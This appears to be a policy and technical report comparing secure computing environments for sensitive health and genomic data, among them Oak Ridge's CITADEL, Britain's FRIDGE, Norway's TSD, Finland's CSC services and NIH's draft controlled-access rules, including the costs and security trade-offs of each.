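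There is also some sign of deliberate misuse in the United States. An anonymous academic's comment on NIH's draft policy, included in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026), referred to recent cases of people improperly sharing data and using the data to promote claims about race differences. The comment gives no names or numbers, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

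These cases show that a committee can judge whether a stated purpose is acceptable but cannot know whether the applicant will keep to it. NIH's annual renewal lets the committee check again, but it mostly sees what the researcher chooses to report. We cannot calculate a rate of misuse from these cases, because we do not know how many approved users behaved properly or how many leaks nobody noticed.

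### AI agents under a user's account

The entry rules are written for human users. A 2020 version of OLCF's policy guide forbids users from sharing accounts or tokens, and Oak Ridge said it would disable an account immediately if it had evidence that more than one person was using it. If a professor starts an AI agent that writes code, submits jobs and opens files under her username, it is unclear whether she has broken the rule, because the agent is not a second person.

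NIH's terms apply more clearly if the agent runs on somebody else's computers. An agent that sends genomes to a commercial model would be giving them to a company, and the professor may distribute the data only to entities named in her request. The company's system would also need an SP 800-171 attestation. If the model runs entirely inside the enclave, neither restriction is an obvious obstacle.

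Even then, the agent would have the researcher's permissions without having been vetted itself. The committee approved an analysis plan and a list of people. In the required research use statement, applicants do not have to disclose which agents will work on the data, what those agents may do without the researcher's approval, or who supplied them. The researcher remains accountable for what happens under her account, so NIH can sanction her, but that does not prevent an agent from copying a file to the wrong folder.

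NIH could easily add those questions to the request form. The answers would only describe what applicants intend to do, so the enclave would also need technical limits on what an agent can access.

### The draft policy and the burden on small institutions

NIH (2025) proposed in December 2025 to extend controlled access to much more of the research it funds. The draft lists 11 kinds of human data:

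- personal identifiers, biometric identifiers and locations precise to within 1,000 meters
- genomic, epigenomic, proteomic and transcriptomic data, which describe genes and their activity
- personal health and financial data
- individual records from clinical trials
- images of the face or head

Researchers would have to protect these data as soon as they produced them, even if they never deposited them in a repository. They could share the data openly if participants had explicitly agreed and the institution judged the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement provided for it. A repository outside NIH's own system would have to review each request in advance, authenticate applicants, restrict sharing with countries of concern, and meet SP 800-171 or an equivalent standard. Data shared before the policy took effect would not need new controls.

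NIH received 142 numbered responses by the March 2026 deadline. Susan Tapert, a psychiatry professor at the University of California, San Diego, gave the most concrete cost figures. Her university had quoted about $100,000 to set up a compliant enclave and $80,000 a year to run it, or about $500,000 over five years. She wrote that building one typically takes 8 to 12 months. A university with one or two genomics groups would struggle to justify building one.

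Other critics questioned whether the standard suits the data or the machines. CASC argued that SP 800-171 assumes an ordinary office system or its cloud equivalent, and asked NIH to use NIST's newer guidance for supercomputers, SP 800-234. It also noted that a rule requiring escorts for visitors would be unworkable in a clinic where staff treat patients and collect research data in the same rooms. Jessica Turner of Ohio State University called the draft "overkill" and warned that controls on head scans would set brain imaging back by decades. AMIA (2026), a medical informatics association, asked for a flexible, risk-based approach and warned that prescriptive standards would burden institutions with few resources.

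Some respondents wanted more protection. Steven Joffe and Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania asked NIH to add data on the microbes and viruses that people carry, because such data can reveal a sexually transmitted infection or stigmatize a group.

Maureen Falvella, NIH's chief information officer, defended the existing security rules in September 2026. She argued that protecting participants' trust requires the same standard whether data are in an NIH repository or on a university's computers. Her argument is strong when researchers copy the data, because if ten universities hold the same genomes, a thief needs to breach only the least secure one. She also said that until recently most research institutions did not have to follow specific security standards, which made them easier targets than hospitals.

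Her statistics are less persuasive. She cites a 300% increase in health care breaches and a 37% rise in ransomware, but her source is a 2020 report. Neither figure measures how often data leaked from university research systems or how many breaches SP 800-171 would have prevented. The single standard is also looser in practice than she suggests, since a university can attest while it still has gaps if it has a plan to fix them, and a foreign university can use a different standard.

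I would separate the case for a common standard from the case for making every campus build its own enclave. Tapert proposed that NIH host a shared enclave, or that one site maintain a compliant system and give collaborators elsewhere access to it. Riverside's fee of a few hundred dollars a year suggests that joining an existing enclave can be much cheaper than building one, although the fee may not cover the full cost of running the enclave.

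At Washington University in St. Louis, for example, departments that instead run their own compliant facilities must pay for them, review them every year and bring in an outside assessor every three years, according to WashU's *NIST SP 800-171 Compliance for Controlled-Access Data Security*. The university says its general cloud services, including those from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, cannot hold NIH's controlled-access data.

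## How a protected job runs on a shared supercomputer

Once its approvals are in place, the hospital team can run its training job on Frontier under CITADEL. The job uses the same compute nodes as open science, but CITADEL adds separate accounts, login nodes and storage, and changes the nodes' configuration while the job runs. In a presentation to Oak Ridge's users, Fuson places CITADEL in the strictest of the center's three security levels, which is for HIPAA and ITAR data. Ordinary work on Frontier falls in the middle level.

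### Accounts and login

The team's project exists only inside CITADEL. Each account belongs to one project, so a researcher on three protected projects has three usernames and three home folders, according to OLCF. The username determines which project's files she can open, which makes it harder to copy one sponsor's records into another sponsor's folder by accident. Oak Ridge separates projects even when the same law covers both, as with health records from VA and from the federal agency that runs Medicare. These separations do not restrict an administrator with root access.

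OLCF accepts direct connections only from internet addresses that the project has registered, so a thief could not use a stolen login from an unregistered one. But a project may register a whole range of addresses, and an infected computer anywhere in that range would pass the check.

The researcher then logs in with a PIN and a code from a hardware token, so an intruder cannot get in just by guessing her password. The token does not help if the intruder already controls her laptop, because he can wait for her to log in and then take over the session.

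The researcher logs in through a node that only protected projects use. It has the same hardware and software as Frontier's ordinary login nodes, but users on the hundreds of open projects cannot see what she types. Members of other protected projects might be able to see it, unless the center also hides users from one another.

At MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, users can see only their own programs and jobs, as Prout, Reuther and colleagues (2024) explain in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation*. This setting protected the laboratory against a flaw in the Slurm scheduler before the flaw was announced.

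### Bringing in the records

The team uses Globus, a file transfer service, to send its records through dedicated data transfer nodes that users cannot log in to. The records go to Arx, the only file system that CITADEL's nodes connect to. Ordinary Frontier jobs cannot reach Arx, so if a team member leaves a folder there open to everyone, most of Frontier's users still cannot read it.

Arx2, the upgraded version, can encrypt data from end to end with an external key manager, according to OLCF's *Arx2 storage system gets a powerful upgrade* (2025). Because the keys are kept apart from the disks, a thief who took disks from the locked cabinets could not read the data. Encryption does not stop an administrator from reading the records while a node is working on them. Guo and colleagues add that encrypting a whole file system does not separate one user from another. Separating them requires a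 different key for each user or group.

Globus also moves data out, so a dishonest team member could easily take the records, since he has permission to read them and to use the transfer tool. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) says that in its older enclave for health data, the Knowledge Discovery Infrastructure (KDI), a staff member reviews each item before it leaves. OLCF's guide to CITADEL describes no such review.

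CITADEL also has no long-term storage, so the team must eventually move its results and trained model elsewhere. The new location needs its own protection.

### Building software without the internet

CITADEL's login and compute nodes cannot reach the internet, so a malicious program cannot send the records directly to its author, and a badly written script cannot accidentally upload them to a public website. The restriction also prevents researchers from installing software the usual way, which is to download dozens of packages from public repositories. Guo and colleagues cite rminer, a data-mining package that depends on 150 others.

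The team has three ways around this:

- It can use the compilers and libraries that Oak Ridge already provides. They match those on ordinary Frontier, so code built there also runs under CITADEL.
- It can download the packages elsewhere, bring them in through the transfer nodes and change its build scripts to use the local copies.
- It can ask OLCF for a partner project on ordinary Frontier. The team builds its software there, in a folder that CITADEL's nodes can read but not change.

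The partner project is the most convenient of these for complicated software because the team can download everything, compile it and test it on invented patient records before a protected job loads the finished program. CITADEL's nodes can only read the folder, so a job cannot use it to pass records back to the open side.

However, an attacker who took over a team member's ordinary Frontier account could use the folder to alter the program that the protected job will run. The altered program could not contact the attacker, but it could spoil the results or hide patient records in a file that the team later exports. Packages from public repositories carry the same risk. Containers, which bundle a program with everything it needs, make programs harder to inspect because some auditing tools cannot read their contents.

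### Why the nodes reboot

The researcher submits her job to a queue called batch-spi, which accepts jobs only from CITADEL's login nodes. When enough nodes are free, they reboot into a special system image, a ready-made copy of the operating system and its settings. This image connects only to Arx and restricts other connections. When the job ends, the nodes reboot again.

The first reboot protects the team from the node's previous user, who may have left a program running or tampered with the operating system. Loading a fresh image removes both. The reboot also disconnects the ordinary file systems, so the job cannot write patient records where other projects could find them.

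The second reboot protects the records from the next user, because parts of them may remain in a node's memory after the job ends. Graphics processors (GPUs) are a particular problem, as Prout and colleagues explain, because a GPU cannot detect a change of user and does not clear its memory. The reboot also lets the node return to ordinary work without its connection to Arx.

A reboot does not clean everything on a node, and Guo and colleagues list resetting GPUs and checking firmware as separate measures. Loading a new operating system does not normally replace firmware, the low-level software stored on a machine's components. A very skilled attacker who altered a node's firmware during an ordinary job could therefore still be present when the hospital's records arrived. OLCF's guide mentions the reboots but no firmware check.

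The new image must also come from a trustworthy server, because whoever controls that server can put spying software on every protected node at once. *Secure HPC* (Nolte, Spicher and colleagues, 2023) reports that the supercomputing center in Göttingen, Germany, keeps its image server behind a second layer of security that most of its other administrative machines cannot get past.

Lincoln Laboratory uses a quicker method. Its scheduler gives each node to one user at a time and runs a script that clears the GPUs after the job. This should prevent most accidental leaks. It is weaker than a reboot if the previous user had gained root access, because the operating system keeps running and that user may have altered it.

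### Risks from the shared machine

During the job, the nodes exchange data over a high-speed network, usually unencrypted because encryption would slow them down. Nolte and colleagues consider eavesdropping a fairly low risk, since the traffic is mostly numbers from the middle of a calculation. I find this less reassuring for AI training, because the nodes exchange updates to the model, and researchers have sometimes reconstructed training examples from such updates.

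Nolte and colleagues worry more that a hijacked node could send traffic to a protected one and exploit an unknown weakness. To prevent this, Göttingen's network hardware blocks traffic between the two groups of nodes. Lincoln Laboratory's firewall allows connections only between programs belonging to the same user or an approved group, but some direct traffic on the lab's fast network bypasses it. Prout and colleagues list this among the leaks they have not closed.

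The nodes also share an operating system design, so one flaw in it can affect them all. In June 2026 the Ohio center began rebooting all its clusters to fix a flaw in the part of the Linux kernel that filters network traffic. The center let running jobs finish first, and six days later 29 nodes still needed the reboot, according to Ohio Supercomputer Center's *Rolling Reboot for Security Fix* (2026). Rebooting before every protected job shortens this kind of delay if the center has already updated the operating system image, but it doesn't fix flaws that nobody has found yet.

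In May 2020, intruders broke into supercomputing centers across Europe, and machines in Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom went offline. Oak Ridge's security team monitors its systems around the clock, according to NCCS. Monitoring may catch an intruder who behaves strangely, but it is hard to distinguish a team member who opens permitted records for improper reasons from any other researcher.

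### What isolation costs

OLCF tells users that the reboots may cause a "slight delay" before a job starts. The cost in computer time depends mostly on how long the job runs. Suppose a job uses 1,000 nodes and each reboot takes ten minutes. Both figures are assumptions for illustration, not measurements from Frontier. The two reboots occupy every node for 20 minutes:

1,000 nodes × 20 minutes ÷ 60 = about 333 node-hours

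| Length of the job | Node-hours of research | Node-hours of rebooting | Extra computer time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 500 | 333 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 333 | 17% |
| 12 hours | 12,000 | 333 | 2.8% |
| 24 hours | 24,000 | 333 | 1.4% |

The percentages would be the same for ten nodes, because the node-hours spent on rebooting and on research both grow in proportion to the number of nodes. In practice, a large job may lose a somewhat larger share of its time if it has to wait for the slowest node to restart.

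Rebooting therefore adds little to the node time of a long training run, but a programmer debugging the code beforehand with five-minute tests would spend four-fifths of the node time on reboots. The team can save most of that time by debugging on ordinary Frontier with invented records, or by running several experiments within one protected job.

Other protections slow the work itself. Göttingen encrypts data before they reach its shared storage and decrypts them only on isolated nodes. When Nolte and colleagues tested the system on a medical task, scoring sleep stages, it ran at 97% of normal speed on average. In a separate test of reading and writing encrypted files, the best setup reached 80% of ideal performance. A job that mostly calculates would therefore lose little speed, but one that constantly reads new scans or genomes could lose more.

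Security patches can slow a system more than either. Spectre and Meltdown are processor flaws that let one program read another's memory. Prout and colleagues report that the patches for them caused a slowdown of 15% to 40%. Some industries would not accept this slowdown, and operating systems added an option to turn the protection off.

Security procedures also take up researchers' time. *Cloud to Ground Secured Computing* (2021) describes a "cumbersome process" in REED, an American university's earlier cloud enclave, where two people had to approve each file transfer. Dropping this rule would have saved time but made it easier for one dishonest user to take data out. Staff also had to watch storage closely because its cost could change sharply.

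### The veterans' records behind CITADEL

CITADEL grew out of a partnership between Oak Ridge and VA that began in 2016. The partners wanted to build a platform for medical research on the records of some 24 million veterans. They also worked with the Million Veteran Program, in which volunteers contribute genetic and health data.

The early work ran inside KDI. In one project, the team took more than 100,000 medical codes, counted how often different codes appeared close together in time, and used the counts to find codes that help identify a disease. It then tried the method on eight conditions, including depression and rheumatoid arthritis. Only anonymous summaries left the enclave, according to ORNL.

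Software could strip names and addresses from the structured parts of a patient's record, but no tool could reliably remove them from free text such as doctors' notes. Jeremy Cohen, who managed the VA program at Oak Ridge, told OLCF that the notes therefore had to stay in a protected environment, a requirement that had ruled out Summit.

Edmon Begoli's group at Oak Ridge built a prototype for the veterans' data, and a second team extended it to other sponsors. Kevin Kerr, the laboratory's security chief, had CITADEL evaluated for months before approving it in 2021. The evaluators included a "red team" of professionals who attack a system to find its weaknesses. An outside body also accredited it. OLCF's announcement does not describe the red team's attacks or findings.

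The first users came in 2022. Ioana Danciu's team at Oak Ridge opened a secure tunnel from KDI to Summit, ran its calculations there and moved the results back, according to OLCF's *ORNL and VA use security framework on Summit for health research*. The team was mapping correlations among millions of items in VA's health records. Adapting the software took many rounds of changes, so the researchers and Oak Ridge's staff had to extend CITADEL to make software development faster.

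The largest published study using the veterans' data on Summit is a genetic analysis of 635,969 people. The researchers looked for links between about 44 million genetic variants and 2,068 traits, such as diagnoses and laboratory results. This took more than 350 billion tests and 500,000 node-hours, according to OLCF's *'Crown jewel' study sets new standard for genomic analysis*. Converting the data for Summit's GPUs had taken years.

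*Diversity and scale* (Verma et al., 2024) reports 26,049 genetic associations across 1,270 traits and groups them into 13,672 regions of the genome linked to a trait. Of these regions, 1,608 became statistically significant only when the researchers included people of non-European ancestry, who make up 29% of the program. Earlier studies had too few such participants.

The study shows what researchers can learn by analyzing sensitive records on a very large computer. It is weaker evidence about CITADEL itself, because OLCF's account of the study does not mention the framework, though KDI lists the paper on its website.

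### San Diego's environment for NIH data

The San Diego Supercomputer Center's secure environment on its Triton cluster has a narrower purpose. UC San Diego designated it compliant with NIST SP 800-171 in January 2026, and Bruch announced it that June. The table compares its published rules with CITADEL's.

| | CITADEL on Frontier | San Diego's Triton cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Health records, personal information, ITAR data | CUI and NIH controlled-access data; no HIPAA or export-controlled data |
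| Usernames | One for each project | One for each user |
| Login | Hardware token, from registered addresses | Duo, a two-factor login service; no mobile devices |
| Internet | None from login or compute nodes | Outbound access from login nodes |
| Compute nodes | Reboot before and after each job | Access only through the scheduler; rules mention no reboots |
| Storage | Separate file system, no long-term storage | Designated storage, no backups |

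The biggest practical difference is the internet connection. San Diego's users can download code from GitHub, contact license servers and fetch public datasets directly from a login node, according to SDSC's *TSCC COMPLIANCE Acceptable Use Policy for CUI/CAD / NIST 800-171–Compliant Operations*. They can try a new package in minutes without a partner project. But a malicious package on that node may be able to send genomes out over the same kind of connection.

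SDSC relies more on its users to follow rules that prevent this. It forbids them to run web browsers, create network tunnels or move protected data to another system. They may not copy data to their own workstations, even by taking a screenshot. SDSC monitors the cluster but not the workstations, so it would probably not notice a screenshot. CITADEL cannot stop somebody from photographing a screen either, though cutting off the internet blocks the quickest way to send out a large dataset.

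The hospital team could not avoid CITADEL's restrictions by moving its project to San Diego. It could train on genomes from dbGaP there, but San Diego's rules exclude patients' personal data and anything covered by HIPAA.

A genomics group outside the University of California that has no enclave of its own can buy computing as needed, starting at about $2,250 for 10,000 units, according to SDSC's *TSCC NIST 800-171 Compliant Environment*. If the group wants its own GPU node, it pays $8,063 for installation and $12,622 a year for operation, or $20,685 in the first year, plus the price of the hardware. These charges are far below the quotation Tapert received for a separate enclave, though the two may not cover the same services.

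### NIST's guidance for supercomputers

The 2024 guide by Guo and colleagues recommends several measures that CITADEL already used, such as cleaning nodes between jobs and applying different rules to different kinds of nodes. Staff from Oak Ridge and Lincoln Laboratory helped write the guide, and it partly records what such centers had learned, so this overlap does not independently confirm that CITADEL works. The guide is conceptual by its own description, so a center cannot claim to comply with it as it can with SP 800-171.

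The guide is most useful where ordinary security advice is impractical. Virus scanners are too slow for a petabyte of storage, so Guo and colleagues suggest checking files as users write them. They also consider it unreasonable to install forensic tools, which preserve evidence after a break-in, on every node.

They recommend separate physical networks for administration and research traffic, which make it harder for a user who takes over a compute node to reach the controls of the whole machine. Centers should also measure how much each security tool slows the system before deciding whether to accept it. Published measurements like Göttingen's help with that decision, and Oak Ridge could help other centers by publishing its actual reboot times.

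NIST followed in May 2026 with SP 800-234, which is closer to a working standard. It is an "overlay", a set of adjustments to an existing list of controls. The overlay starts from the moderate baseline of SP 800-53 and adapts 60 controls to supercomputers (Guo, Licata et al., 2026). CASC wanted NIH to use SP 800-234 in place of SP 800-171.

The overlay came too late to shape San Diego's environment, which the university had designated as compliant four months earlier. NIH's rules still refer to SP 800-171, so a university that adopts the overlay must also show that its system meets the older standard.

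## Secure environments on British and European public computers

CITADEL and San Diego's cluster both protect data inside a machine that one organization runs. Britain is instead attaching parts of its national supercomputers to secure environments that already exist elsewhere. Norway put a small cluster inside its secure environment. Finland runs secure desktops alongside large shared supercomputers and is still building the link between them. The European Union has passed a law that sets requirements for secure health data environments, but researchers cannot request data under it until 2029.

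### British trusted research environments

In a typical trusted research environment (TRE), researchers work with the data through a remote desktop. At King's College London, they open an encrypted connection to a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on a larger one and already has the project's software and data. The virtual machine has no internet access. Only people the project has nominated may use the separate virtual machines that bring data in and take results out.

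Trusted research environments (TREs) developed separately over the past decade, usually within a single sector and with limited computing power, according to *K8TRE and FRIDGE* (Harding, Li and colleagues, 2026). A common specification called SATRE now describes what TRE operators should do about governance, computing and data management. The Eastern England Secure Data Environment reported meeting all of SATRE's mandatory statements and 98% of its 147 statements overall, according to DARE UK (2026), a program that funds shared infrastructure for sensitive data. This self-reported score is weaker evidence than an outside audit.

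Britain has plenty of processors elsewhere. Its AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists mainly of Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 Nvidia superchips, and Dawn in Cambridge, with 1,024 Intel graphics processors, according to the UK Government. Neither was built as a TRE. FRIDGE (Federated Research Infrastructure by Data Governance Extension) is an attempt to connect TREs to AIRR supercomputers. The Alan Turing Institute leads it with University College London and the universities of Cambridge and Bristol.

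### How FRIDGE borrows part of a supercomputer

The FRIDGE team chose to install a smaller "satellite" on each supercomputer instead of a complete TRE. The satellite cannot operate without an existing TRE, which the team calls the home TRE. Researchers continue to work in the home TRE and send only their heavy computing to the satellite.

Suppose the hospital team is in London and works in a TRE at King's. Its leader first needs the data owner to approve the research plan. A resource allocator, probably a government-appointed national body, separately approves the computer time, according to the Alan Turing Institute. This resembles the split between NIH and Oak Ridge, except that the home TRE coordinates the rest of the process.

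Staff at Cambridge or Bristol then cut a group of computers off from the internet and the rest of the supercomputer. They hand control of this group, called a tenancy, to the home TRE, whose administrators install their own software and open a secure tunnel to it. The two parts of the TRE can then communicate only with each other (O'Reilly, 2026, *FRIDGE*).

The tenancy contains two networks, each with its own Kubernetes cluster. Kubernetes is software that runs and manages containers across many machines. The access cluster receives requests from the home TRE, and the isolated cluster holds the patient records and runs the jobs. According to the Alan Turing Institute, a firewall between the two clusters allows only three kinds of connection: administrators' commands, researchers' job requests and the isolated cluster's requests for software.

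The team's leader uploads the records to storage that jobs can read but not change. Approved researchers need extra permission to send jobs to the supercomputer. Those who have it put their program in a container and submit it with a description of the job. The program runs without administrator privileges, and the researchers download the results to the home TRE through the same interface.

Installing software is easier on FRIDGE than on CITADEL. FRIDGE's access cluster can fetch containers from approved public collections, such as Docker Hub, and keep copies for the isolated cluster. Researchers can also upload their own containers. As on CITADEL, a malicious package could not contact its author but might hide records in the results.

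The designers also planned for a program that breaks out of its container and takes over a node. Even then, the firewall should stop it from sending data out. The Alan Turing Institute's *Architecture and Governance* states the aim that no single failure can cause a leak. Showing that FRIDGE meets this aim would take an attack test like the one CITADEL went through before approval.

When the research ends, the host removes both clusters and the two organizations close the allocation. The host must then give assurance that the sensitive data are gone or unrecoverable, according to the Alan Turing Institute's *FRIDGE Lifecycle and Data Flow*. The data owner may have no direct relationship with the host, so it depends on the home TRE to obtain that assurance.

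### Who is responsible for the data

The home TRE keeps most duties. It accredits the researchers, manages the data, controls the data's encryption and decides which results may leave. Under the Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the supercomputing center looks after the hardware, the network, the Kubernetes clusters and the isolation of the tenancy. A joint group of technical staff, governance experts and researchers handles daily risks and reports to a senior board, which includes a role for patients and the public.

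The arrangement is meant to reduce legal work. According to the Alan Turing Institute's *FRIDGE*, the data owner does not need a new data-sharing agreement with the supercomputing center because the borrowed computers formally become part of the home TRE. TREs that rent computers from a public cloud already divide responsibility similarly.

FRIDGE could avoid a lot of legal and policy work. SAIL, a Welsh TRE, reviewed 120 of its policies and protocols and drafted a consortium agreement with 18 schedules to prepare for a different kind of cooperation, in which several TREs analyze data together, its head of legal affairs, Sharon Heys, told a DARE UK webinar. SAIL had more to settle than FRIDGE does, including charges between partners and a veto for data owners. But FRIDGE still has to persuade each data owner that a supercomputer in another city belongs inside the boundary the owner originally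 approved.

FRIDGE's documents say the host must not be able to see inside a tenancy, but O'Reilly acknowledges that the host technically can if it breaks the hosting agreement. He says FRIDGE may therefore not be sufficient for highly sensitive data. A follow-on project, TRUSTEE, is testing whether trusted execution environments can prevent the host from looking inside.

### What FRIDGE had shown by late 2026

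DARE UK reported that an early prototype sent jobs from a TRE to a supercomputer and returned the results safely. By July 30, 2026, the team had implemented FRIDGE on Dawn and Isambard-AI and published its code, documentation and governance materials. At a webinar that day, the team said it had proved the shared responsibility model. It did not report having a service open to researchers, and described the next project as "progressing towards production".

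That project, AIRR-BRIDGE, has £487,300 for 12 months of work, according to DARE UK's *AIRR-BRIDGE*. It will connect TREs at the Turing and King's to the supercomputers and use real data to study heart images, brain images and breast cancer samples. O'Reilly lists several collections for this work, including one with 170,000 brain MRI images from about 40,000 patients. These studies are a much more demanding test than a prototype, because many projects will want to use the same large datasets under different permissions.

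UK Biobank is also a partner. FRIDGE would block the direct route from the supercomputer to the internet, but results return to the home TRE. Preventing a leak like the one UK Biobank discovered in April 2026 would therefore still depend on the home TRE's export controls.

Most of the unsolved problems O'Reilly lists are about running a service. The team has to keep one shared, updated copy of each dataset, fit FRIDGE into the government's process for allocating computer time, support researchers who have no home TRE, and find a way to serve hundreds of projects and thousands of researchers. The UK Government's *AI for Science Strategy* (2025) promises to build on FRIDGE, but only to "explore" how AIRR could give secure access to important health datasets.

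### Norway's cluster inside the secure area

The University of Oslo began a pilot of TSD, Norway's service for sensitive data, in 2008 and launched the current service in May 2014, according to the university's *TSD white paper*. The university operates TSD with Sigma2, which provides Norway's national research computing.

TSD keeps data and backups in a central vault. The University of Oslo considered its regular network too open, so it disconnected TSD from that network and allows only a few ways in. According to Sigma2's *Sensitive Data Services*, each project has its own virtual machines, which researchers reach through a remote connection, and the computing cluster is inside the same secure area. A job therefore never has to leave the secure environment to reach a larger computer, and no second organization has to set aside part of its machine.

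The drawback is limited capacity. Sigma2's *A Colossal Step Forward for Senstive Data Research* (2025) announced a new cluster, Colossus, with 2,880 processor cores and 12 graphics processors, four of them powerful Nvidia H200s. More than 3,000 projects can use it, each with a default quota of 100,000 CPU hours, ten times the previous amount. The quotas work only because most projects use far less, since 3,000 full quotas would take 300 million hours, or about 12 years of nonstop work by every core.

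The limit on graphics processors matters more for AI. Running all 12 continuously for six months would provide about 53,000 GPU-hours. Under Britain's strategy, large AI-for-science projects can receive between 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU-hours over six months. The smallest of those awards is almost four times what all of TSD could supply, although the chips differ. TSD could suit a team adapting an existing model to several thousand patients' records, but it could not support training a large model from scratch.

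Sigma2 also announced an interface that lets other TREs send jobs to Colossus. This is similar to FRIDGE, except that Colossus is already inside a secure environment.

### Finland's secure desktops and the link to its supercomputers

CSC, Finland's national computing center for research, runs secure desktops and supercomputers. Its SD Desktop service gives each project virtual machines with no internet connection. Since 2022 CSC has also offered an audited version for reusing health and social records, such as those in national registers. To use it, a team needs a permit from Findata, Finland's authority for such data, or from the organization that keeps the register.

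In the audited version, researchers cannot bring in their own data, scripts or programs, and can open only the data in their permit. Only the project manager can export results, according to CSC's *Sensitive Data Desktop for secondary use of health and social data*, which also says the service has no graphics processors (GPUs). CSC's *Data management* says that CSC added GPU desktops, available on request, in November 2026, but does not specify whether the audited version includes them.

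Finland loosened its control over exports of research results from secure environments in May 2026. CSC used to submit researchers' results to Findata for checking. Under the amended law, researchers assess the risk that their results could identify someone and notify Findata of everything they plan to export. Findata can ask to see results when the risk is high. This should get harmless tables out faster, but an official may never see a risky result if the researcher misjudges it.

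Teams that need more computing power have had few good options. In a pilot, researchers could send jobs from SD Desktop to Puhti, one of CSC's supercomputers. The system downloaded encrypted files to a node that no other job could use, decrypted them on the node's local disk, ran the program, encrypted the results and cleaned the disk. Each job could use only one node, with 40 cores. CSC rated these jobs as more secure than ordinary work on Puhti but less secure than work on SD Desktop.

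CSC has since shut down Puhti. It planned to open a secure tenant for sensitive data on its new national supercomputer, Roihu, toward the end of 2026. According to a guide that the Finnish language archive Kielipankki last revised on October 28, CSC is still working on linking SD Desktop to Roihu and plans to link it to LUMI later.

LUMI, in the northern Finnish town of Kajaani, is a much larger machine that CSC operates for a group of European countries. It protects projects mainly with ordinary file permissions, as most shared supercomputers do. LUMI (2026) also reports that CSC scans for weaknesses, keeps all data in Finland and undergoes external audits against the security standard ISO 27001. Customers can put personal data there under a processing agreement, but they must first tell LUMI who controls the data, what types of data they are and what types of people they describe (LUMI,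 2026, separate document).

Despite those measures, LUMI is still unsuitable for the hospital team. Kielipankki's *Processing Sensitive Data via CSC Services* (2026) warns that CSC's supercomputers are unsuitable for medical personal data. The machines do not encrypt project files or the traffic between nodes, so an intruder with administrator rights could read everyone's data. Kielipankki suggests that researchers first reduce the sensitivity of their data on SD Desktop, for example by transcribing recorded interviews and replacing the names. This is much harder with brain scans or genomes.

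CSC's report on 2025 is more optimistic, calling Roihu and LUMI-AI "secure environments for analyzing sensitive data" (CSC, 2026). LUMI-AI is LUMI's planned successor for AI work, and the European body buying it announced the contract only on August 31, 2026, so CSC was describing its intentions for at least one of the two machines. Kielipankki's account is the better guide for anyone choosing where to put data today.

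### What EU law will require

The European Health Data Space, Regulation (EU) 2025/327, will give researchers a common route to health records across the EU. They will apply to a health data access body in a member state, which normally has three months to decide and can extend that by another three. The law allows them to use the records to train AI systems. They will have to work in a "secure processing environment", which Article 73 requires to:

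- admit only the people the permit names
- use state-of-the-art measures against unauthorized reading, copying, changing or removal of data
- let only a limited number of identifiable people load, inspect, change or delete data
- give each user a separate identity and access only to the data in the permit
- keep logs that identify users and what they did, with access logs lasting at least a year
- monitor whether its security measures work.

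Users may download only non-personal data, such as anonymous statistics, and the access body must review what they ask to download. It must also arrange regular audits, including by third parties, and correct any shortcomings. Finland's new export process may be hard to reconcile with the review requirement if Findata reviews only the results it considers risky.

Article 73 does not require an environment to hide data from its operator. CSC, for example, manages the encryption keys for SD Desktop, so a few highly privileged administrators could in theory read the data, according to Kielipankki. The regulation would require such access to be limited and recorded. It sets no minimum amount of computing power, so an access body could comply with an environment too small to train a large model.

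The regulation takes effect in stages:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | The regulation enters into force |
| March 26, 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission to set detailed technical and security rules for the environments |
| March 26, 2029 | Researchers can request most types of health data |
| March 26, 2031 | The rules extend to further types, including genomes and clinical trial data |

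Europe's largest public AI computers belong to a separate program, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers with member states. It supports AI Factories, which combine computing with data and expert help. No AI Factory appears to offer a secure processing environment approved under the health data regulation. The detailed rules for these environments are not due until 2027, so an AI Factory that advertises secure computing cannot yet show that it meets them.

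The LUMI AI Factory still needs much work before it can handle sensitive data. CSC says Aitta, the factory's service for running trained models, is not intended for such data. EuroHPC JU (2026) says the new LUMI-AI supercomputer should support datasets that are "often confidential". The phrase could refer to company secrets or patient records, which would need different permissions. If CSC's secure tenant on Roihu works, it could give LUMI-AI a tested design before researchers can apply under the new law.

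### How the systems compare

CITADEL is the only one of these systems with a record of running protected jobs on a very large supercomputer. The audited Finnish desktop leaves approval to an outside authority but offers far less computing power. If FRIDGE becomes a regular service, it could combine a data owner's existing controls with a national AI supercomputer.

| System | Where data rest | Who approves users | Large GPU jobs | Who checks outputs | Who audits |
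|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITADEL, United States | Separate storage at Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge and the project leader | Yes | No review in its user guide | An outside body accredited it |
| FRIDGE, Britain | Encrypted storage in the tenancy during a project | Home TRE, under the data owner's terms | Planned; not yet in production | Home TRE | Joint board monitors risk; no outside auditor specified |
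| TSD, Norway | Central vault in Oslo | Project's administrators | No; 12 GPUs in the new cluster | Project members with export rights | No auditor named by Sigma2 |
| Audited SD Desktop, Finland | Encrypted storage at CSC | Findata or the register's owner, by permit | No | Researchers; Findata if risk is high | Audited against Findata's rules |
| LUMI, Finland | Ordinary project storage in Finland | Project leader | Yes, but unsuitable for medical records | No routine check | CSC and outside ISO 27001 auditors |
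| EU health data law, from 2029 | Secure processing environment | Health data access body | No minimum set | Health data access body | Access body arranges audits, including by third parties |

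## Hiding data and models from the computer's operator

Under both CITADEL and FRIDGE, an administrator with full rights over the hardware can still read the hospital team's records while a job is using them. A trusted execution environment is meant to prevent this, and is fairly effective against an administrator working only through software, but much less effective against one who can physically open the server. Frontier and Isambard-AI appear to lack the hardware needed to use one for AI training.

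### Encrypted memory and attestation

Current server processors from Intel and AMD usually protect a whole virtual machine by encrypting its memory with a key that the host's operating system never receives. An administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.

Encryption would not help much if the administrator could start an altered copy of the virtual machine that sent him the records. The processor therefore computes short digital fingerprints of the software it loads at start-up, and changing even one line of code changes a fingerprint. It then signs the attestation, a report containing the fingerprints. Before sending anything secret, the hospital can check the signature and compare the fingerprints with the ones it expects.

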